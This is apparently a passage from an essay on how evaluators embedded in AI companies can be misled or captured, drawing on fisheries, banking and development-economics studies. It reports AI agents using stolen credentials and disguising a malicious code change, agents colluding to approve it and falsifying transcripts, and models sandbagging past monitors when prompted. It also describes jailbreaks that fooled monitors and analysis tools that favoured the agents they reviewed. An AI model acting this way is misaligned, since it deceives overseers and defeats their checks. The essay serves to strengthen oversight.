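Both sets came from OpenAI, so a company determined to deceive the evaluators could have altered them together. Records made by someone other than the host provide a stronger check. For example, Hugging Face reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts supported that date.

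More access doesn't always make clear what the evidence means. In its later study of Anthropic, METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. METR also depended on how well staff could judge their own work, because the twelvefold productivity estimate drew on Slack polls and interviews, according to The Indian Express.

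### Behaviour that changes under observation

Fisheries offer a good way to measure how people behave when nobody is watching. Observers on fishing boats record what crews catch and throw back. Crews land and sell fish with or without an observer aboard, so researchers can compare landings from the two kinds of trip.

Observers may end up on unusual trips, or crews may fish differently because an observer is there. In *Can the data from at-sea observer surveys be used to make general inferences about catch composition and discards?*, Benoît and Allard (2009) separate these two problems and find signs of both in Canadian fisheries. In *Evaluating the Observer Effect for the Northeast U.S. Groundfish Fishery*, Demarest (2019) compares trips that the same New England boats made close together in time. Crews tended to make shorter trips and keep less fish when an observer was on board.

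Such differences can badly distort an estimate. Suppose a fleet makes 100 trips and throws back 1 tonne of fish on each observed trip and 3 tonnes on each unobserved one. If observers cover 20 trips and assume the rest are similar, they will estimate a total of 100 tonnes, when the true figure is 260. If they cover 50 trips, the true figure falls to 200, but the estimate is still 100. Extra observers reduce the amount thrown back, but the estimate remains too low unless they cover every trip.

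AI models pose a similar problem, because they can often tell a test from real work. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of tests and real interactions. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current ones can probably do better.

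METR warned in 2025 that training might teach a model to recognise tests without reasoning about them, and thought Anthropic had overstated how confidently it could rule this out. Charnock and colleagues cite a more recent finding by OpenAI that its Astra model, when prompted, could deliberately underperform in ways that evaded monitors designed to catch this. The finding doesn't show that Astra does this unprompted.

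Embedded evaluators can avoid part of the problem by reading records of ordinary work, especially work that agents did before anyone planned an inspection, because it contains no artificial scenario for the agents to recognise. But the agents may still have believed that someone was monitoring them, and ordinary work offers few opportunities for serious misconduct. An agent that behaves well while fixing a web page might behave differently if it found an administrator's password. Evaluators therefore need tests as well, which they could make more realistic by starting from a real task and changing one detail.

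Reading old records also helps because staff may become more guarded once an evaluator joins their meetings or messaging channels, especially after the dismissals at OpenAI. An engineer might speak frankly to an evaluator over lunch but stop writing about ignored alerts in a channel the evaluator can read.

Evaluators could borrow the fisheries method and compare what a team wrote in the months before and after the evaluators arrived. If complaints about alerts halved while the alerts stayed as frequent and took as long to resolve, staff had probably started complaining elsewhere. This comparison requires access to old messages, which companies may be reluctant to give.

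### AI tools that misread the evidence

Krell, the security specialist who doubted that six people could audit Anthropic, told Global Security Mag that auditors of large systems make real findings in the areas they reach, and that the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". AI tools let evaluators examine much more of a system, but the tools also make mistakes.

In the Hugging Face investigation, many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Wijk and colleagues searched them with agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also hard to check. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft figure, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two collections of transcripts.

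The tools also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they analyzed. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first analysis might have overstated the problem. One of its reasons was that the attacker had received approval on the message board, but that approval came from other agents taking part in the attack.

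The researchers could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them. They saw no specific case of it lying, but about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were running on Sol.

Other research suggests that AI judges can favour models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al., 2025) compared AI judges' scores with human ratings to account for real differences in quality. It found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers, and those of models from the same family, higher than the quality justified. Those models are now old, and scoring an answer is a different task from recognising misconduct. The Hugging Face investigation did not test whether another developer's model would have read the transcripts less charitably, so favouritism is only one possible explanation for what the researchers saw.

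Evaluators could have a second model from another developer read the same records. A company will not want to send its transcripts to a competitor, but evaluators could run an open-weight model on the company's own machines, much as Hugging Face did when it analysed the attack. The cases where the two models disagreed would be good ones for a person to read.

Evaluators can use staged misconduct to measure how much their own tools miss, as well as to test a company's monitors. In the Hugging Face investigation, the search for falsified transcripts found 96 cases but missed falsification by the agent that had set up the main message board. If the researchers had planted 40 examples and the tool had found 30, its catch rate would have been 75%. That would suggest about 128 real cases, or more if the real ones were harder to spot than the planted ones.

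### Agents that argue their case

An agent may also influence an evaluator directly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

The study did not test trained observers, who may be harder to persuade. A person deciding whether to donate can act on a good argument alone, whereas an evaluator can compare an agent's explanation with the record of what it did. But an evaluator who is short of time may accept a convincing explanation without checking it, and an agent that has worked on a system for weeks may know far more about it than the evaluator does.

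In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers could not question the main model involved, so it could not argue with them. They still encountered its reasoning through summaries by AI tools, which often favored the model's account. The evidence that agents could influence such tools is stronger than the evidence that they could influence trained people. Charnock and colleagues report that during METR's test at Anthropic, basic jailbreaks, which are messages that trick a model into ignoring its instructions, reliably fooled the company's AI monitors, even when the monitor had received a warning about the attack.

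Hiding an agent's reasoning from evaluators would remove some of its influence on their judgment, but they would also miss much more. In METR's tests, access to that reasoning raised monitors' average catch rate from 52% to 80%. It might be better for evaluators to read the agent's actions first, write down a provisional judgment, and then read its reasoning. If the reasoning changed an evaluator's mind, a colleague who had not read it could check whether the evidence supported the change.

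## When the observer gains by staying silent

An evaluator can find and understand a serious fault but leave it out of the report because it gains more by staying silent. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Tirole worked out when an observer will do this and what it costs to prevent it.

### Tirole's model

The model has a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The agent here is the person the supervisor watches, such as a factory worker, not an AI agent. The principal can't see how difficult the agent's job is or how hard the agent works at it. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence about this and sometimes finds nothing.

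Tirole assumes that the principal can verify any evidence the supervisor produces. The supervisor therefore can't invent evidence, but can hide it by claiming to have found nothing. The principal can't disprove that claim, because supervisors often do find nothing.

Suppose a job takes ten hours on a slow machine and six on a fast one, and labour costs $20 an hour. The factory owner can't tell which machine the worker has, so she pays $200 to be sure the job gets done. A worker with a fast machine gains $80, because he earns ten hours' pay for six hours' work. If the foreman photographs the fast machine and shows the owner, she will pay only $120. The worker would therefore pay the foreman up to $80 to keep the photograph from her. A worker with a slow machine would be happy for the owner to see it, so nobody would pay to hide a photograph of that one.

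Let *S* be the host's stake in silence, meaning what the host would lose if the observer reported. Let *φ* be the share of that stake that the host can turn into a benefit for the observer, and *r* the observer's reward for reporting. The host would spend up to *S* on silence, and spending *S* would give the observer a benefit of φ × S. No offer that the host is willing to make can beat the reward if:

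r ≥ φ × S

If the worker can hand over cash, *φ* is 1, and the owner has to pay the foreman at least $80 for the photograph, which is all it saves her. If the worker can offer only favours that the foreman values at half of what they cost him to provide, *φ* is 0.5, so a $40 reward is enough and the owner keeps the other $40.

In Tirole's model, the principal foresees bribes and sets terms that make them pointless, so no one pays them. An organisation with no known bribery may therefore be spending a lot to prevent it.

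Other economists have changed the assumptions. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, studied a supervisor who monitors effort, and found that possible collusion costs the principal nothing extra as long as the reports are verifiable. Supervisors whose reports nobody can verify are much less useful, because they can invent accusations as well as hide evidence. AI evaluators report both verifiable and unverifiable findings. A transcript of an agent disabling a monitor is fairly easy to verify if the agent couldn't alter it, but an evaluator's impression that engineers are afraid to raise problems is hard to verify.

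A host can also pay an observer to stop looking. Bac and Kucuksenel's *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (2006) shows that the principal can sometimes ignore this danger when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Investigating an AI company is slow and expensive, so that exception is unlikely to apply. An evaluator who avoids an awkward system will have nothing incriminating in their notes. Evaluators could make such avoidance harder by recording which systems they decided not to examine, and why.

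### The price of an evaluator's silence

Suppose an evaluation firm discovers that a developer's monitor misses a whole class of agent actions. Publishing the finding would delay a launch and cost the developer $5 million. The developer doesn't dare offer the firm cash, but it can offer future contracts for work it doesn't need. The firm would have to do the work, so it would keep only 20% of the fees as profit. If it published instead, it would earn $400,000 in profit from other clients who value frankness.

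The developer could spend up to $5 million on contracts, which would be worth $1 million to the firm. That is more than $400,000, so the firm would gain by staying silent. Just over $2 million in contracts would be enough.

| Remedy | Example | Reward for reporting (r) | Most that silence could be worth (φ × S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $400,000 | 20% × $5m = $1m |
| Raise the reward | A public fund pays the firm $700,000 for a confirmed finding | $1.1m | 20% × $5m = $1m |
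| Lower the stake | The developer may repair the fault before publication, which cuts its loss to $1.5m | $400,000 | 20% × $1.5m = $300,000 |
| Obstruct the transfer | The firm may not accept new work from the developer, so only small favours remain | $400,000 | 5% × $5m = $250,000 |

Each remedy has a drawback. Rewarding findings works in Tirole's model because the supervisor can't invent evidence, but an evaluator whose findings rest on judgement could exaggerate them to earn the reward, so a bonus for accuracy is safer. Reducing penalties would lower the stake, but it would also give the developer less reason to keep its safeguards working. Allowing the developer time to make repairs is a better way to lower the stake, because the developer is still accountable for the fault.

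Even if contracts are banned, the developer can still offer jobs and access. Suppose one of the firm's researchers earns $200,000 a year, and the developer would hire her for $500,000 because her work is worth that much to it. The job offer costs the developer nothing on balance and would raise her pay by $300,000 a year. Access is similar, because letting METR back in burdens Anthropic much less than it benefits METR.

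The formula understates the danger in these cases, because the observer can gain more than the host gives up. A host that can easily provide something the observer values highly can secure silence about even fairly minor embarrassments. Reducing the observer's gain relative to the host's sacrifice won't help much. It would be better to remove the host's control over the benefit, as a legal right of entry does for access. A waiting period before an evaluator can join the developer does something similar for jobs, but only weakly, because a patient evaluator can still look forward to the job.

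*φ* isn't fixed either. *A Theory of Supervision with Endogenous Transaction Costs* derives the cost of side deals from the stake, the accuracy of the supervision and how much the supervisor dislikes risk. A cautious evaluator may heavily discount a vague hint of future work, since the host could break its word and the evaluator would have little legal recourse.

### Capture without a bargain

Tirole's supervisor knows that something is wrong and hides it for gain. Other accounts of capture involve no hidden evidence at all.

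The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few firms that each stand to gain millions will organise and lobby, while millions of customers who each lose a few dollars will not. Politicians then give the industry favourable rules in return for votes and money, so even an inspector who enforces them honestly serves the industry.

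AI developers might persuade a government to require evaluators to check only that a company has a written safety policy. The evaluators could report truthfully that every company has one, and readers would learn nothing about what the agents do. Paying these evaluators more for honesty would not help, because they are already honest, so someone would have to change what they are required to check.

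Cultural capture works by changing the observer's opinions. The legal scholar James Kwak, writing about the financial crisis, argued that regulators can come to favour an industry's positions because they identify with its people, respect their status and move in the same circles. An evaluator captured this way sees the evidence but sincerely judges it less serious than an outsider would. Rewards for reporting do little here too, because the evaluator doesn't believe there is much to report.

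This could well happen at AI companies, because many evaluators and safety researchers have similar training, read the same papers and have friends or former colleagues in common. An evaluator may also accept a developer's assumption that it has to move fast because its rivals will, and so regard a gap in monitoring as unavoidable. The remedy is to include people who don't share that assumption, such as an inspector from another industry, although they will need longer to understand the technology.

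### Bank examiners with different employers

American banking allows an unusually clean comparison of two kinds of observer. Since the 1990s, state and federal examiners have inspected many state-licensed banks in turn, alternating every 12 or 18 months. The bank's condition doesn't affect whose turn it is. Both examiners give the bank a CAMELS rating, which covers its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market risk.

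*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered state banks with assets below $10 billion from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners, who then partly undid the downgrades by raising ratings more often. The gap was largest in the rating for management, where examiners probably have the most room for judgement.

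States with more lenient examiners had higher rates of bank failure, and more of their banks were unable to repay government aid from the financial crisis. Individual banks were also more likely to get into severe difficulty later if state examiners had been more lenient towards them. These correlations don't prove that tougher examiners are more accurate, because a weak local economy could cause both lenient examinations and failing banks.

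Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were more lenient mainly because they cared about the local economy and had less money and expertise. Local unemployment had the largest effect of the factors studied, so state examiners were softest on banks in hard times, when early action may matter most. A 2012 draft of the study suggested that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states, but by 2013 the researchers had found no support for corruption, including the theory that examiners go easy on banks because they hope to work for them.

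A state examiner who fears that downgrading a bank will reduce lending in a struggling town has a reason to soften the rating, even if the bank offers nothing in return. AI evaluators can have similar motives. METR and Redwood, for example, worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in, and a government evaluator might worry about the national economy. Disclosing who pays an evaluator won't reveal these motives, so readers also need to know what else the evaluator hopes to achieve.

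The comparison with banking is limited in several ways. Researchers could study thousands of banks, with a common rating scale and a long record of later failures. AI has only a few leading developers, and its evaluators have no common scale, so two who disagreed about a company might have examined different things. State examiners also have a legal right to inspect. They were lenient even though no bank could refuse to let them back in, which suggests that a right of entry alone won't make AI evaluators strict.

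### Head teachers in Kenya and nurses in Udaipur

State bank examiners worked for a government close to the banks' customers, but head teachers are much closer to the people they watch. In a Kenyan experiment that Michael Kremer and Daniel Chen described in 2001, head teachers had to record preschool teachers' attendance and award a prize to those who came regularly. If a teacher didn't qualify, the school kept the prize money.

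The head teachers reported enough attendance for all the teachers to receive their prizes. Researchers who made unannounced visits found that these teachers were absent as often as teachers in schools outside the programme. Poor record-keeping is an unlikely explanation, because careless errors would have left some teachers without prizes.

A head who withheld a prize would have had to face an angry teacher the next morning. In terms of Tirole's model, the teacher could offer goodwill, which the head valued highly and the teacher gave up nothing to provide. The head had only a weak reward for honesty, since the money went to the school and not to the head.

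These head teachers managed the teachers and ran the school with them, so they were not third-party observers. An evaluator who visits an AI company for three weeks doesn't depend on the engineers' goodwill in the same way, but one who stays for a year, eats with the engineers and needs their help every day is closer to the head teachers' position.

Automatic monitoring avoids this problem because nobody has to decide whether a colleague deserves a second chance. IPA's *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural India* describes an experiment from 2003 to 2006 in 113 informal schools in Udaipur district. In some of the schools, cameras recorded teachers' attendance, and their pay depended on the record. Over 30 months, these teachers were absent 21% of the time, compared with 42% in the other schools. An AI company could similarly decide in advance what will happen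 when an alert stays open too long. But the teachers probably couldn't edit the photographs, whereas AI agents have already falsified transcripts.

The same district also shows how officials can defeat an accurate record. In surveys that Banerjee and Duflo discuss, health workers in India were absent more than 40% of the time. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Glennerster and Duflo, 2008) describes an experiment in which a nongovernmental organisation recorded whether government nurses were at local health centres, and the government punished those with the worst attendance.

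The monitoring was extremely effective at first. But after a few months, the local health administration began to let nurses claim more and more "exempt days", which didn't count against them. Eighteen months after it began, the programme was completely ineffective.

Suppose a nurse is scheduled to work 20 days and an observer correctly records that she came in on eight. Her attendance is 40%. If officials exempt ten of the days she missed, the same correct count gives her an attendance of eight days out of ten, or 80%.

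This failure doesn't fit Tirole's model neatly, because the observer had no need to hide anything. The people who received the reports could keep them from having any effect. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that supervisors with any discretion over incentives quickly undermine them. Attendance was also a poor measure of what patients needed. Even while more nurses were coming to work, each centre saw fewer than one patient at any given time, down from two or three patients two years earlier.

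An AI developer could improve its monitoring figures in the same way, by exempting some agent runs from the policy. Evaluators should therefore report how many runs the developer has exempted, who approved the exemptions and whether the number is growing. The problem could easily be worse than in Udaipur, where the health administration and the nurses were separate parties. A developer both commits the failings that an evaluator reports and decides what to do about them.

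### Village roads in Indonesia

If local observers are so unreliable, outsiders may do better. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested this in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. In randomly chosen areas, every village learned before construction began that auditors would definitely come and read their findings to a public meeting.

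Olken also tried to increase monitoring by the villagers. Officials had to explain their spending at public meetings, but few people went without an invitation, and the village head usually decided who got one. In some villages, his team distributed 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting. In others, it attached anonymous comment forms to the invitations and had someone read out a summary of the replies.

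To measure corruption, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. His team also built four short test roads to find out how much material disappears during honest construction.

| | Change in the share of spending that was missing |
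|---|---|
| Certain audit by outsiders | Down about 8 percentage points |
| Invitations to villagers | Down 2 to 3 points, too little to distinguish from chance |
| Invitations with comment forms | Down 1.5 to 3 points, too little to distinguish from chance |

The share of road spending that went missing was 27.7% in villages where an audit was not guaranteed and 19.2% in villages where it was. The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the visit, because villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards.

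The auditors' findings had some basis in fact, since villages with better scores for their paperwork had less money missing by the engineers' separate measurements. Auditors found at least one problem in 90% of villages, but most of the problems were procedural, such as missing receipts, and would not have proved theft. This may be why so much money still disappeared. Audits seem to have worked best where the village head faced an election within two years. In those villages, only about 6% of spending was missing.

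Audits may also have pushed officials towards other ways of profiting. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. The auditors didn't check who had been hired. An AI developer that knows which systems an evaluator will examine could similarly move risky work elsewhere.

The villagers were better observers than the average suggests. Invitations reduced missing wages by between 14 and 22 percentage points but made no difference to missing materials, even though villages spent far more on materials than on wages. Villagers seem to have known more about missing materials than about missing wages, so ignorance doesn't explain the difference. A worker who complained about stolen wages might recover some of his own money, but if he complained about missing gravel, he would bear the risk alone and share the benefit with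 the whole village.

Who handed out the comment forms also mattered. Missing spending fell by 5 to 9 points when schoolchildren took the forms home, although the estimates are imprecise, but it did not fall when neighbourhood heads distributed them. In villages where the heads did so, the replies were more favourable to the project even though more money was missing, probably because the heads gave the forms to the project's supporters.

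Evaluators inside AI companies often depend on the company to find or approve the employees they interview. The company can give them a misleading picture just by choosing cheerful employees, without any manager threatening anyone. An evaluator could avoid this by picking names at random from the staff list, as the schools in effect did for the villages.

Outside auditors did better in Indonesia partly for reasons that don't yet apply to AI. They worked for the national government, villages couldn't turn them away, and village officials could do little for their careers. The roads also remained in place, so engineers could dig them up months later to check the accounts. An AI agent's temporary computing environment may disappear within hours, so anyone checking an evaluator's report will need records saved at the time.

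### When a second observer helps

Instead of trying to find one observer whom nobody can capture, a principal could use several. Suppose that each observer has a 30% chance of being captured, in which case they report nothing, and otherwise detects a given problem 70% of the time. One observer then reports the problem with a probability of:

0.7 × 0.7 = 49%

If two observers fail independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it is:

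1 − (1 − 0.49)² ≈ 74%

If their failures always coincide, the second observer adds nothing and the chance stays at 49%.

Real cases probably fall in between. For example, a developer might capture all its observers or none of them, while each honest observer makes their own mistakes.

| | One observer | Two observers | Three observers | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures are independent | 49% | 74% | 87% | Nearly 100% |
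| Capture is shared, but mistakes are independent | 49% | 64% | 68% | 70% |
| All failures are shared | 49% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

If a single 30% chance of capture applies to all observers together, adding observers cannot raise the chance of a report above 70%. A third observer raises it from 64% to about 68%, whereas reducing the chance of capture to 10% raises it to 82% with only two observers. A principal who already has two observers should therefore find out whether the same developer could put pressure on both before paying for a third.

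Extra observers can also make silence too expensive to buy. In the example of the faulty monitor, the developer could silence one evaluation firm with about $2 million in contracts and save $5 million. If two firms had the evidence, silencing both would cost about $4 million and still be worthwhile. With three firms, it would cost about $6 million, and the developer would do better to let them publish. But this works only if each firm's silence is expensive. If all three merely want to be invited back, the developer can offer that to each of them at little cost.

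Charnock and colleagues expect assessments to need several evaluation organisations as they cover more technical subjects. That would add expertise, but each subject would still have only one observer if the organisations divided the subjects between them, as OpenAI's four assessors mostly do. If even 10% of the work overlapped, a principal could compare two organisations' findings about the same systems.

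Overlap can weaken observers as well. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reexamined the Indonesian experiment and found that encouraging villagers to participate reduced missing spending only where an audit was not certain. They argue that people monitor officials less when they expect effective auditors to do it. The audit may also have already deterred the theft that villagers would otherwise have stopped.

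AI evaluators might rely on one another in the same way. Suppose two evaluators each work less carefully because the other is there, so that an honest one detects a problem 50% of the time instead of 70%. The chance that at least one reports it is then 58%, still better than the 49% from one careful evaluator. Detection would have to fall to about 41% before adding the second evaluator made a report no more likely. To keep them from relying on each other, the principal could hide each evaluator's conclusions from the other until both have written their own.

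The banking study suggests that timing matters too. Before the alternating system, state and federal examiners both oversaw these banks in every period. Agarwal and colleagues found that having them take turns was significantly more lenient. It saved paperwork but gave each bank regular intervals without its tougher examiner. Some banks' accounts also began to change as a federal examination approached, which suggests that the banks were preparing for it.

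Having two observers at once isn't enough if neither can make the other act. Two federal agencies oversaw Washington Mutual, which had $300 billion in assets when it became the largest bank failure in American history. A congressional investigation blamed the failure largely on delays in corrective action caused by the agencies' inconsistent oversight. If two AI evaluators disagree about whether a fault is serious, someone has to decide promptly which to believe, or the developer can treat the disagreement as a reason to wait.

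### How anyone could recognise capture

A captured evaluator's report may look exactly like an honest report on a well-run company. To tell the difference, someone has to compare the report with other evidence.

One check is to compare the report with the evaluator's own notes. If the notes describe a serious fault that the report omits, the evaluator can't claim to have missed it through inexperience. There may still be a good explanation, such as a later test that showed the fault was harmless, but the evaluator should be able to produce that test. The check requires a copy of the notes in escrow, since both the evaluator and the host might want the notes to be lost.

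A second inspection can reveal bias even when the original evaluator's notes show no sign of it. Suppose another team finds 20 serious faults and 20 minor ones in the same systems. If the original evaluator reported 14 of each, it missed some faults but doesn't seem to favour the host. If it reported 14 of the minor faults and only 4 of the serious ones, it is reasonable to suspect capture. The serious faults might have been harder to find, so the second team should also judge how hard each fault was to detect.

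Researchers can also compare an evaluator's reports under different terms of work, as Duflo and colleagues did with audit firms in Gujarat. An AI evaluator might write milder reports in the months before a contract renewal, or its staff might do so shortly before joining the developer. With so few evaluations, one or two examples would prove little, but a public register of contracts and job moves would let others look for a pattern as evidence accumulates.

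None of these comparisons would reliably catch cultural capture, because a second team from the same circles might agree with the first. A better test would be to remove the company's name from a description of the evidence and ask experts from other industries how serious it is. If the experts consistently rated it more serious than the evaluators did, either the evaluators had adopted the company's view or the experts had misunderstood the technology. The two groups would have to discuss individual cases to find out which.

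People cite reviews like METR's from May 2026 as evidence that observers are not captured. That review found that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. According to METR, Anthropic counted a missing survey answer as a negative one and overlooked the danger that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

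METR did not give Anthropic an all-clear in its review. It also released the original review alongside an updated one that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, and recommended that readers use the original. Both are evidence against the simplest kind of capture, in which the evaluator suppresses all bad news.

But METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models was very low. It based this on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. The review criticised Anthropic's reasoning without suggesting that it withdraw a model or delay a launch, so Anthropic probably had little to lose from it.

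Tirole's condition predicts that an observer will report low-stakes findings and hide high-stakes ones. In the invented example, the evaluation firm would publish any finding that cost the developer less than $2 million and could be persuaded to hide any that cost more. A reader who saw only the published criticisms might conclude that the firm was not afraid to criticize the developer.

Publishing a very damaging finding is much stronger evidence that an evaluator is honest than publishing a mild criticism. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an evaluator is captured and would hide a very damaging finding. If honest evaluators publish a mild criticism in 40% of reviews and captured ones do so in 30%, seeing one lowers the reader's estimate only to 43%. If honest evaluators publish a very damaging finding in 40% of reviews and captured ones do so in 2%, seeing one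 lowers the estimate to 5%.

A host may even benefit from mild criticism, because it makes the evaluator's later praise more credible. There's no evidence that Anthropic or METR thought this way, but readers can't rule it out from the review alone.

Since October, when METR gained employee-like access, it has had more to lose by offending Anthropic. Its November criticism of the company is therefore somewhat stronger evidence of independence than the May review. A harder test of that independence would be if METR found a fault that could stop a launch, Anthropic disagreed, and METR had to decide whether to publish before the two had settled the next round of access.
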